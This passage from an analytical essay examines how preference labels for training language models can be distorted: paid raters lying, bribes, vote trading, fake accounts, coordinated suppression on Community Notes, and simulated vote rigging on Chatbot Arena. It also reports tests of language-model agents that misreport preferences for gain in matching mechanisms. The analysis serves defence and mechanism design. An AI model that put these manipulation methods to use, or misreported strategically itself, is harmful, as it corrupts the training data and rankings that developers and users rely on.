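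These experiments trained models on average judgments of single items, so they do not measure how easily a collector could steer the top cycle. But strategyproofness does not prevent such steering, since it concerns only what raters report. A collector who uses past labels to assign items may even give raters a new reason to misreport, because a false label could later get them assigned to the items they care about.

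Liu, Guo and Conitzer partly remedied this by having a rule that ignored judgments set half of the video assignments, leaving the collector to choose only the rest. The gap fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points, and from 9.00 to 3.47 with another image model. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar content was less dependable. It narrowed the gap for videos but not for chatbot conversations, and in one split it widened the gap in unsafe labels by 24 percentage points.

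A developer can go further and assign all the raters at random, which leaves the collector nothing to choose, but chance still affects the result. In the larger chatbot design, models trained on different assignments, all made without regard to past judgments, disagreed on an average of 13 per cent of new items.

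## Raters who are paid

Many raters work for money, and strategyproofness does not account for their pay. It guarantees that a rater cannot get a result she prefers by lying, but not that she gains anything by being honest. Under the top cycle, a label that is not pivotal leaves the winners unchanged whether it is true or false. The result then gives her no reason to prefer honesty, so even a small payment for a false label can be enough to make her lie.

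Suppose the developer pays a bonus whenever a rater's label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. The rater prefers response B to response A but expects 70 per cent of the others to mark A. She gets the bonus 70 per cent of the time if she marks A and 30 per cent of the time if she marks B, so lying earns her an extra 0.4 of the bonus on average. If the bonus is instead for matching the majority of a five-person panel that includes her, lying earns her an extra 0.57 of the bonus on average, because a majority is easier to predict than one colleague.

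Her honest label affects the result only if she is pivotal, in which case B wins instead of A. If p is the chance of that and v is what B's win is worth to her in money, she lies under the first scheme when

0.4 × bonus > p × v

The table assumes that the bonus is 10 cents and that each colleague independently marks A with a probability of 70 per cent.

| Raters on the panel | Chance that she is pivotal | Value of B's win above which she stays honest |
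|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 15 cents |
| 17 | 4.9% | 82 cents |
| 101 | 0.0013% | about $3,070 |

The last column shows how much she would have to be willing to pay for the developer to train on B instead of A for one prompt. Few raters would pay even 15 cents. Paying her the same fee whatever she marks preserves the strategyproofness guarantee but gives her no reason to read the responses.

### Checking a rater's work

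Developers often check raters against an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who reads carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Let p be the probability that she prefers the first response when she reads carefully, and q the probability that the expert prefers it. They then agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 0.6, a rater who always reads carefully agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent she would get by tossing a coin. If their tastes are opposed, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.8, she agrees only 32 per cent of the time. She would then earn more from an agreement bonus by tossing a coin than by reading, and more still by guessing what the expert likes. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500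 checked labels per rater to tell careful work from careless.

Liu and colleagues propose giving the rater some comparisons twice and checking whether her two labels match. Even a careful rater may be unsure, so they let δ be the probability that she picks at random after reading. Her labels then match with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. If δ is 0.1, a careful rater (η = 1) matches herself 95 per cent of the time, and one who always picks at random (η = 0) does so 50 per cent of the time. They expect δ to be small, but this may be optimistic. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68 per cent of their choices, which implies a δ of 0.64 if they were all careful.

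A bonus for consistency distorts a vote much less than a bonus for agreement. A rater who tells the same lie twice earns no more than an honest one, so the bonus gives her no new reason to lie. But she can be perfectly consistent without reading the responses, for example by always marking the longer one.

Unpaid users are harder to check because the developer cannot make them repeat comparisons. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while careless ones should pick each about half the time. This is still an agreement check, so a user who honestly prefers the weaker model's style may look careless.

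### Haste and machine-written labels

A rater who earns a fixed amount per label earns more by working faster, and employers may also demand speed. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper report about a rater of Google's Gemini models whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

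Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing this. The best recent measurements come from paid surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes. They suspected participants of using a language model if they both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using one.

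Xu and Malkin suspected 8 per cent of Prolific participants of using a language model in the basic five-minute survey. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk they suspected 83.7 per cent, although both groups had approval rates above 98 per cent for earlier work. When they asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they suspected no one. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

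These figures concern written answers, whereas a preference label needs only a click. Only 67.4 per cent of the suspected participants correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others, even though the leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of them used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest without paying attention. The same people might therefore label preferences carelessly rather than use a chatbot to do it.

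The difference matters for a majority vote. In the earlier example where 60 per cent of potential raters prefer x to y, a panel of nine careful raters favours y about 27 per cent of the time. If each label has an even chance of being a coin toss, this rises to 38 per cent. But if four of the nine consult the same chatbot and it picks y, all four vote for y. Then x wins only if the other five all prefer it, so y wins 92 per cent of the time.

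Paying raters to take care would not fix every bad label. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. She probably had no preference that a bonus could reveal. The less consistent raters also judged prompts less harmful on average, so removing them changed many majority verdicts. Part of that pattern may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

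### Labels that follow the client's guidelines

Some raters choose a response they like less because their employer told them to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, is his main example of the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They gave raters written instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75 per cent as a soft cut-off. A rater who prefers B but marks A because the guidelines favour A has done this job correctly, although her label is false if it is treated as a vote. The top cycle of such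 labels reflects what most raters think the developer wants, and the developer can reasonably overrule them if they are wrong about that.

Coyne argues that raters cannot both extend the designers' judgment and exercise independent authority, because selecting them for agreement removes their independence. By this argument, a developer who wants raters to vote should not test them against her own answers or pay them for agreeing with each other. She also has to tell them which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. If raters choose differently, the majority margin mixes votes with guesses about policy.

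### Bribes

An outsider who wants A to win can also pay raters. A simple bribe works if it exceeds p × v plus any pay the rater expects to lose by taking it. On the panel of 17 in the table, a rater who values B's win at a dollar would mark A for about 5 cents.

A conditional bribe can be even cheaper. Suppose three raters all prefer B. The outsider promises each of them one cent for marking A, plus the full value she places on B's win if her label is pivotal. Accepting leaves her one cent better off whatever the other two do. All three mark A, so A wins three to nothing, no rater is pivotal, and the outsider pays three cents in total.

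The outsider needs to know roughly what B is worth to the raters and to see their labels. A developer can make the labels harder to see by giving raters no record of them, although a rater could still take a screenshot. The choice of voting rule helps little, since strategyproofness only rules out gains that come from changing the result.

### Paying by comparison with other raters

Peer prediction is a family of schemes for paying people when nobody can check their answers. Each person's payment depends on how her report compares with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction alongside strategyproof RLHF as a response to raters who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

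The simplest scheme pays raters a bonus for agreeing, which tempts those with minority views to lie. It also pays everyone the bonus if they all always mark the first response. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a remedy that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013. Two raters share one task, and each also does a separate one. Each rater gains a point if their answers to the shared task match and loses a point if their answers to the separate tasks match. If both always give the same answer, the gain and the loss cancel, so they earn nothing. Honest raters gain points on average if their answers match more often on the same task than on different ones.

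This remedy requires the tasks to be independent and statistically alike. Comparisons from one list of responses are not independent: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is probably better than z. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base their payment on this connection. It uses three linked comparisons:

1. Rater 1, whose pay is to be decided, compares x with y.
2. Rater 2 compares a third response, z, with y.
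3. Rater 3 compares z with x.

If rater 1 marks x, she gains 2 units when rater 2 marks z, because both raters then prefer another response to y. She loses 2 units when rater 3 marks z, because that label counts against x. If she marks y instead, she gains 2 units when rater 2 marks y and loses 2 units when rater 3 marks x. The table gives her total pay in each case.

| Rater 2 prefers | Rater 3 prefers | Pay for marking x | Pay for marking y |
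|---|---|---|---|
| z to y | x to z | 2 | −2 |
| z to y | z to x | 0 | 0 |
| y to z | x to z | 0 | 0 |
| y to z | z to x | −2 | 2 |

The payment is nonzero only when the other two labels place z between x and y. In the first row they imply the order x, z, y, so rater 1 gains by marking x. In the last row they imply the reverse order. The developer can add 2 to every payment so that no rater owes money.

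### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Chen and colleagues assume that everyone's labels come from the same underlying probabilities and that, before reading the responses, raters have no reason to expect one to be better than another. They also assume strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a rater is more likely than not to prefer x to y, and more likely than not to prefer y to z, her probability of preferring x to z is higher than either of those probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property.

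Suppose all six quality orders of the three responses are equally likely. A rater prefers the better of two adjacent responses with probability 0.7, and the best response to the worst with probability 0.9. If rater 1 finds x better than y, this suggests that x is strong and y is weak. By Bayes' rule, the chance that rater 2 prefers z to y is now 58 per cent, and the chance that rater 3 prefers z to x is 42 per cent. Marking x therefore earns rater 1 an average of 2 × (0.58 − 0.42) = 0.32, and marking y loses her 0.32.

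So honesty is her best choice if the other two are honest, which makes honest labelling by all three an equilibrium. A weaker form of transitivity would not guarantee this. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues, raters prefer the better of two neighbouring responses with probability 0.9 but prefer the best response to the worst with probability only 0.6. Raters are still more likely to prefer the better response in every pair, but an honest label now loses 0.21 on average and a false one gains 0.21.

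In equilibria where all raters use the same strategy, they all label honestly, all reverse their labels, or all ignore the responses. Ignoring the responses earns nothing on average, but reversing every label pays as much as honesty. Chen and colleagues do not rule out more profitable equilibria in which raters use different strategies, though they think these would take complex coordination.

Raters could easily coordinate by using the same chatbot. If all three raters in the example copied labels from one chatbot with a consistent ranking, each would earn 0.67 on average, about twice what they would earn by labeling honestly. Shnayder and colleagues mention the general concern that raters may do better by coordinating on an unintended source of information.

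### Sushi, music and polarised raters

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women of similar age and background. They averaged each woman's pay over 100 draws, each consisting of three kinds of sushi and two other participants. Average pay was positive for 76 per cent of the women with the real rankings, but for only about half when everyone's labels were random. A woman also tended to earn less when her labels were random and the others' were honest. Results were similar for all 5,000 people in the dataset, with 78.5 per cent earning a positive amount.

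The comparison with random labels shows that the payment rewards effort, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate lies. Because reversing a label reverses the pay, anyone with negative average pay would have earned more by reversing all her labels. Chance could explain many of these cases, since 100 draws leave a lot of noise. The majorities in the selected group were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but strongly transitive for only 69 per cent of these sets.

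The second test used the music site Last.fm and a variant of the payment for social networks. Each of 1,892 users had only to report whether she listened to a given artist. She gained by agreeing with a friend and lost by agreeing with someone who was not a friend. For Lady Gaga, honest users earned 0.37 on average and 76 per cent of them had positive pay, while random reports earned almost nothing. For the Beatles, honest users averaged only 0.137. These results support rewarding agreement with the more similar of two people, but the test involved no preference labels.

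Polarised raters are a harder case. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and easy to use. Suppose a rater from the first group prefers x to z to y and knows that both of her fellow raters prefer y to z to x. She would lose 2 units by labelling x and y honestly and gain 2 by lying.

The form of the bonus can also affect whether raters answer honestly. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that employers usually prefer payments that don't rise linearly with the score, such as a prize for passing a threshold. A rater offered such a prize cares about her chance of passing rather than her average score. They found that no existing peer prediction scheme naturally makes honesty the best strategy under all such payments without strong assumptions, and they designed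 one that does for questions with two possible answers.

### Combining payment with the top cycle

Peer prediction assumes that raters care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. The strategyproofness theorem instead assumes that raters care only about the result. A rater who cares about both stays honest if lying costs her more in pay than she expects to gain from the result.

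In the example above, a false label costs a rater 0.64 units on average. If she sees one chance in 20 that a lie will improve the result by an amount worth $2 to her, she expects to gain 10 cents from it, so each unit must be worth at least 16 cents to deter her. The voting rule has to keep the expected gain from lying small, and the payment has to make a lie cost more than that gain.

The top cycle rules out gains from lying under the Fishburn comparison, but a rater who knows the odds of the final selection may still expect to benefit from a lie. The payment encourages honesty only if the other raters are honest. Using both can therefore make honesty an equilibrium, but it cannot make honesty a rater's best choice whatever the others report, as strategyproofness requires.

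Majority cycles cause a more basic conflict, because the payment then rewards labels that contradict every majority in the cycle. Suppose raters know that a third of them rank three responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. One rater compares A with B, one honest colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. The first colleague prefers C with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Marking A over B therefore loses the rater 2/3 of a unit on average, and marking B over A gains her 2/3, although two thirds of raters prefer A. The same happens on the other two pairs.

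Strong transitivity rules out such a cycle in the population, so the bonus-penalty payment is most reliable where the top cycle is least needed. Chen and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for judgments of quality on which people broadly agree. For those judgments, a large enough panel will usually produce a Condorcet winner, and the main problem is getting raters to read what they are comparing. Where raters disagree about values, a developer who wants an honest vote would do better to pay a flat fee and check for carelessness with repeated comparisons.

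## Partisan groups and raters who can see the result

A political group, a company or an online community can ask its members to label responses the same way. If the running count is public, the group knows how many more labels it needs. The top cycle removes the incentive for some joint lies, but it does not prevent extra accounts or deals between members.

### Lies that a group tells together

Brandt and Lederer show that the top cycle is group-strategyproof. No group of raters of any size can misreport together so that every member gets a set of winners she prefers under the Fishburn comparison. This holds whatever the other raters report.

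The proof for a single rater also works for groups. If all members of a group prefer the set that results from misreporting, their honest labels all support the same side on every pair that matters, so a joint lie can only weaken that side. A group whose members share one ranking therefore cannot get a better result by misreporting than by labeling honestly.

The guarantee does not cover a group in which some members lose and others compensate them. The compensation can be money, as with the bribes discussed earlier, or votes traded across prompts. Suppose five raters label a medical prompt and a political prompt, each with two responses.

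| Prompt | Raters for the honest winner | Raters for the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2, 3 and 4 (cautious answer) | 1 and 5 (frank answer) |
| Political | 1, 3 and 4 (neutral answer) | 2 and 5 (opinionated answer) |

Rater 1 cares mostly about medicine and rater 2 mostly about politics. If rater 2 marks the frank answer and rater 1 marks the opinionated one in return, both results flip. Each gets the result she wants on the prompt she cares about more, while raters 3 and 4 lose on both. The theorem treats each prompt as a separate vote, and in each vote either rater 1 or rater 2 is worse off.

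Such a deal depends on trust, because each trader would do even better by breaking her promise while the other keeps hers. With five raters, the traders can tell from the results who kept her promise, but in a large pool they can't unless the developer publishes individual labels.

Groups can also exploit a known method of final selection more easily than individuals can. If a lottery among the winners would make it worthwhile to create a cycle, a group can change the result of a contest that no member could change alone.

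### Fake accounts and new supporters

Suppose 101 raters compare responses A, B and C. A beats B by 54 to 47, B beats C by 52 to 49, and A beats C by 66 to 35, so A is the only response in the top cycle. Switching one rater's label on a pair changes the margin by two votes, while adding an account changes it by one.

| Contest | Margin | Switched labels to reverse it | Added accounts to tie it | Added accounts to reverse it |
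|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| B over C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A over C | 31 | 16 | 31 | 32 |

A tie can be enough to add winners, because the top cycle treats it as an arrow in both directions. Suppose someone who prefers C to B and B to A opens seven fake accounts that all report this ranking. A and B now tie, C beats B by 4, and A still beats C by 24. C can reach A through B, so all three responses win.

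Seven accounts therefore add C to the winners, though it was 31 votes behind A. Their owner prefers both new winners to A, so she gains even under the Fishburn comparison. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares results for a fixed group of raters and new accounts change the group.

Seven real people with the same ranking would have had the same effect. Recruiting honest supporters is not misreporting, and arguably the vote is then working as it should. But a developer who wants to know what the public thinks still has a problem if one side has filled the panel with its supporters.

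Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem of fake accounts. If a larger group can outvote a smaller one, a person with enough accounts can pass for a larger group. The developer has to check identities, or invite a random sample of people instead of accepting everyone who signs up.

Requiring a larger lead to win a contest keeps the top cycle strategyproof. It makes a result harder to reverse but easier to turn into a tie. Suppose A leads B by 7 votes, and a lead of 5 votes or fewer counts as a tie. An attacker then needs 13 accounts instead of 8 to make B beat A, but only 2 instead of 7 to make them tie.

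### How close a result is to changing

Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019), in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, propose a measure of how secure a winner is. A winner's margin of victory is the smallest number of majority contests that someone would have to reverse to remove it from the set of winners. For a losing alternative, it is the smallest number of reversals that would bring it into the set, written with a minus sign. They assume that no contest is tied.

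Under the top cycle, every losing alternative has a margin of victory of −1, meaning that reversing one contest can make it a winner. It loses to every winner, and reversing any one of those losses gives it a path to that winner and from there to everything else. Removing a winner can take more reversals, but never more than half the number of alternatives. With ten responses, for example, at least one of the winner's nine rivals beats four or more of the other eight. It therefore loses at most five contests, and reversing them makes it the Condorcet winner and so the only member of the top cycle.

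Some contests are much easier to reverse than others, so Brill and colleagues also let each contest have a weight. If a contest's weight is the number of labels someone would have to switch to reverse it, A's margin of victory in the example is 4. Switching four labels makes B beat A, and B then wins alone because it already beats C.

C needs 16 switched labels to beat A directly, but only six to enter the set through B: two to beat B and four to make B beat A. Brill and colleagues use a standard shortest-path algorithm to quickly find the route that needs the fewest switched labels for a losing alternative. They can also quickly find the fewest switched labels that would remove a winner, which must reverse enough contests to cut it off from some other alternative.

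Even the weighted measure can overstate how many people an attacker needs, because one rater can change several labels. Four raters who switch from ABC to CBA reverse both contests that C needs. They would not do this for their own benefit, since their honest ranking puts A first. The margin of victory is therefore a better guide to the risk from errors, bribes and stolen accounts than to the risk from self-interested lies.

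In *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, Döring and Peters (2024) similarly suggest counting the votes that would have to change for the result to change, and treating a low number as a possible reason for a recount. Their results cover the Borda count and two other rules, but not the top cycle.

Brill and colleagues also propose using the margin of victory to rank the winners. It cannot separate them in the earlier example with four responses and five raters, because reversing a single pairwise result can remove any of the four. If B beat A instead, B would be the only winner, and if A beat D instead, A would be the only winner. Even where the measure does separate the winners, using it for the final selection would lose the top cycle's guarantee, which requires that this selection not depend on the labels.

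### Agreement between camps

Majority margins don't show which camp supporters belong to. Suppose 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning people vote on whether to publish each of two fact-checking notes. All 60 people on the left and nobody on the right support the first note. Thirty-six people on the left and 24 on the right support the second. Both notes win by 60 to 40, so no pairwise rule can distinguish them.

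Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, can. Users write notes on misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. This approach is known as bridging. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula with which the algorithm predicts a rating:

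rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the biases of the rater and the note. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Its basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

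If μ and i_u are 0, and f_u is 1 for people on the left and −1 for people on the right, the average rating is i_n + f_n on the left and i_n − f_n on the right, so i_n is halfway between the two averages. The first note has averages of 1 and 0, so i_n and f_n are both 0.5, and the algorithm rejects it as too partisan. The second note has an average of 0.6 on both sides, so i_n is 0.6 and f_n is 0, and the algorithm publishes it.

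The size of each camp does not affect this calculation. If the left doubles its numbers and the new members rate as the old ones did, the first note wins a majority vote by 120 to 40, but its i_n and f_n stay the same. Bridging therefore partly protects against a camp that floods the vote with supporters or fake accounts. An attacker could still try to evade this by first giving the accounts a rating history typical of the other camp.

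The weakness of bridging is that a minority can block a note. Truong and colleagues measured this by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, and matched the real system's pattern of activity. They gave each note a true helpfulness and bias so they could check whether the algorithm decided correctly.

In a test where 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones unpublished. With realistically sparse ratings, it typically left more than 40 per cent unpublished, even though all the raters were still honest.

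Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When these raters made up about 12 per cent of the total and did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The algorithm filters out raters whose ratings match its decisions less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked well when there were few bad raters, but it no longer caught them once there were enough to change the decisions.

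Raters who coordinated against one side's notes did more selective damage. When they made up about 20 per cent of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side and left the other side's notes almost unaffected. Suppressing 90 per cent of the targeted notes took between 5 and 19 per cent of all raters, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

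The simulated attackers knew exactly how helpful and how biased each note was, which real attackers would not know. But the honest raters behaved just as the algorithm assumes, which should have made its task easier.

Whether these attackers are lying depends on what they are asked. Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, so the attackers' ratings are false. In a vote on whether to publish the note, the same answer would be honest because it expresses what they want. If 20 per cent of voters always oppose a note, it still wins a majority when more than 62.5 per cent of the others support it. Majority voting therefore resists a small, determined minority better than bridging does, but it is more vulnerable to a large camp that votes as a bloc.

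### Rigged leaderboards

Companies care strongly about how their models rank on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote. Researchers have simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena using copies of its past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues added votes to a record of about 1.7 million and found that hundreds of new votes could be enough to raise a model's rank.

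Such a small number of votes can matter because the leaderboard fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together, so a vote between any two models can change the rank of a third. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this to the Borda count, which Bradley-Terry scores approximate.

In an analysis of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models, an attacker could raise a model by up to 20 places by adding strategic votes equal to about a tenth of the total. Adding ten copies of a different, carefully chosen model could raise it by up to 15 places. Combining both attacks with a third, choosing prompts that suit the favoured model, could raise it by up to 45 places.

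All these attacks were simulated. When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts. They already limited how fast users could vote and were adding a login and other checks to make attacks more expensive.

The top cycle would prevent some of this. The contest between two models depends only on votes that compare them, and a copy of a losing model also loses to every winner, so adding copies of losers does not change the winners. But votes between other models can still affect whether a model is in the winning set, as when C entered the set through B, and enough fake accounts can reverse any close contest. The top cycle also returns only a set of winners, so it cannot replace a full ranking.

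Close results are a problem even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the leader on Chatbot Arena by removing only 0.003 per cent of the votes. They removed the most influential votes they could find, so losing the same number at random would rarely matter. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, were considerably more stable.

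### When raters can see the count

The strategyproofness theorem holds for every possible combination of labels, so it already covers raters who know how everyone else voted. Showing them the count cannot make a lie benefit them under the Fishburn comparison. But they can see which contests are close. If a rater also knows how the developer will choose among the winners, she can work out whether a lie would raise her expected value without guessing what the others reported.

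An attacker who can see the count also knows how many accounts she needs. Suppose she wants B to beat A in the example with 101 raters. If she can see that A leads by 54 to 47, she needs eight accounts. If she knows only that each rater independently prefers A with probability 54/101, she needs 24 to be 95 per cent sure of succeeding.

Hiding the votes makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. Min and colleagues ran a simulation with 25 models. Attackers who had access to past votes raised their models by about five places on average, while those who saw only the published scores raised theirs by about three.

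A visible count can also distort the result when nobody is trying to manipulate it, because raters who are unsure may follow the majority (herding). Truong and colleagues note that crowdsourced accuracy ratings are ineffective when raters are not independent.

Suppose again that 60 per cent of potential raters prefer x to y. A majority of nine independent raters will favour y about 27 per cent of the time. If the last six see the first three labels and copy the majority, y wins 35 per cent of the time, as it would with only three raters. The final count is then at least eight to one, so the result looks secure even though only three people judged independently.

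A partisan who votes early has more influence when later raters copy the majority. If one of the first three of nine raters always marks y and the last six copy the majority, y wins 64 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when the other eight all judge independently.

### Language models as strategic voters

A rater who sees every vote still has to find a lie that works. This is easy for a computer when the list of responses is short and the final selection is known. Five responses have only 120 possible rankings, so a simple program can try them all. Raters could also ask a language model for advice, or developers could use language models as voters.

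*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find such lies, using a benchmark of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five alternatives. The model votes on behalf of one voter, given her true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. The voter can gain by lying in exactly half the elections, and a program finds all of these by trying every ballot. Different prompts ask the model to vote sincerely or strategically, remind it that honesty is important, or tell it to act as an expert in voting theory.

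The paper gives baselines for comparing language models, but no results for the models themselves. A voter who picks a ballot at random finds a profitable lie in 22 per cent of the elections where one exists. The figure is 13 per cent under the Borda count and 30 per cent under instant runoff.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe an earlier study of more than 100,000 neural networks that learned to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for them to manipulate and instant runoff was difficult, the opposite of what the random ballots suggest. The number of profitable lies evidently doesn't predict well how easily voters find them.

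The benchmark does not include the top cycle. Its five rules each choose a single winner, but the top cycle could be tested the same way if a fixed priority order were used to pick one winner from it.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some direct evidence from systems that match participants with partners according to their rankings. Its language-model agents had full information about everyone's preferences. Agents who misreported got better partners under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank an option first. Under a more complicated mechanism called EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even where a profitable lie should have been possible. The results do not show whether the agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately about them. A developer should not count on either problem to keep voters honest, since an exhaustive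 search for a profitable lie avoids both.

### What to hide and what to publish

Hiding the count until labelling ends prevents herding and makes it harder for raters to work out which lies would benefit them, with little downside. Deciding what to publish afterwards is harder. If the developer publishes only the winners, nobody outside can check that she counted correctly or see how close the result was.

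Truong and colleagues could test Community Notes only because X publishes its code and data. Facebook and TikTok have introduced versions of the system, but neither gives outsiders access to the algorithm or data. Public records may also help expose an attack. In the simulations, coordinated raters reduced the share of targeted notes published from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, a drop that outsiders might notice.

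Publishing everyone's full ranking would reveal too much, even without names. A briber could tell a rater to put the losing responses in an unusual order and then look for that order in the records. Ten responses can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so the briber could give each rater a different order.

The top cycle needs only the pairwise totals. For ten responses, the developer can publish the totals for the 45 pairs, so anyone can recompute the winners and see which contests were close. Readers can't tell from these totals whether the labels came from real people, so she would also need to let an independent auditor inspect the labels and accounts.

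This arrangement suits a one-time vote. On a leaderboard, or in a training programme that keeps collecting labels, each published count helps attackers plan for the next one. Delaying publication makes the totals less useful to them, as long as enough new labels arrive in the meantime.

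## Votes on the principles of an AI constitution

A developer can also ask people to vote on written principles for a model's behaviour. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a list of such principles, called a constitution. For each prompt, a language model judges which of two responses fits a principle better, and these judgments replace raters' preference labels. Anthropic's staff wrote the first constitution for its model Claude. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write another in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

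### From votes to principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, and turned away anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

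The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but 34 is the average per statement.) Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, insulting and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers looked for agreement across opinion groups. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into clusters. Here it found two groups, A and B. A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of its support in each group:

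GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A pass lowers a statement's consensus score as much as a disagreement does. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public statements with the highest consensus until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement to qualify had a score of 0.723. To reach that score, a statement needed about 85 per cent support in each group if support was equal, or 72.3 per cent in one group if support in the other was unanimous. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that...". Anthropic (2023) reports a final total of 75 principles.

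Most statements were not controversial, and the median consensus was 0.70. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two statements that were left out of the public constitution because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

Like the Community Notes algorithm, group-aware consensus can give different scores to statements with the same overall support. Before the researchers removed invalid participants, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. Suppose everyone in A and 60 per cent of B agree with one statement, and 86 per cent of each group agree with another. Both are supported by 86 per cent of all participants, but the first scores 0.60 and fails, while the second scores 0.74 and passes.

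*Community by Design* (2025) grants that this measure serves a crucial goal but calls it largely ad hoc. The measure also gives members of the smaller group more influence. With these group sizes and equal support in both groups, one vote in B moves the consensus about 1.8 times as much as one vote in A. Since Polis infers the groups from the votes, a participant who belongs in A could copy B's typical answers on statements she cares little about to gain more influence over the other statements.

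### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the later exercise that produced the rankings in CoVal. Participants living in 19 countries ranked responses, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

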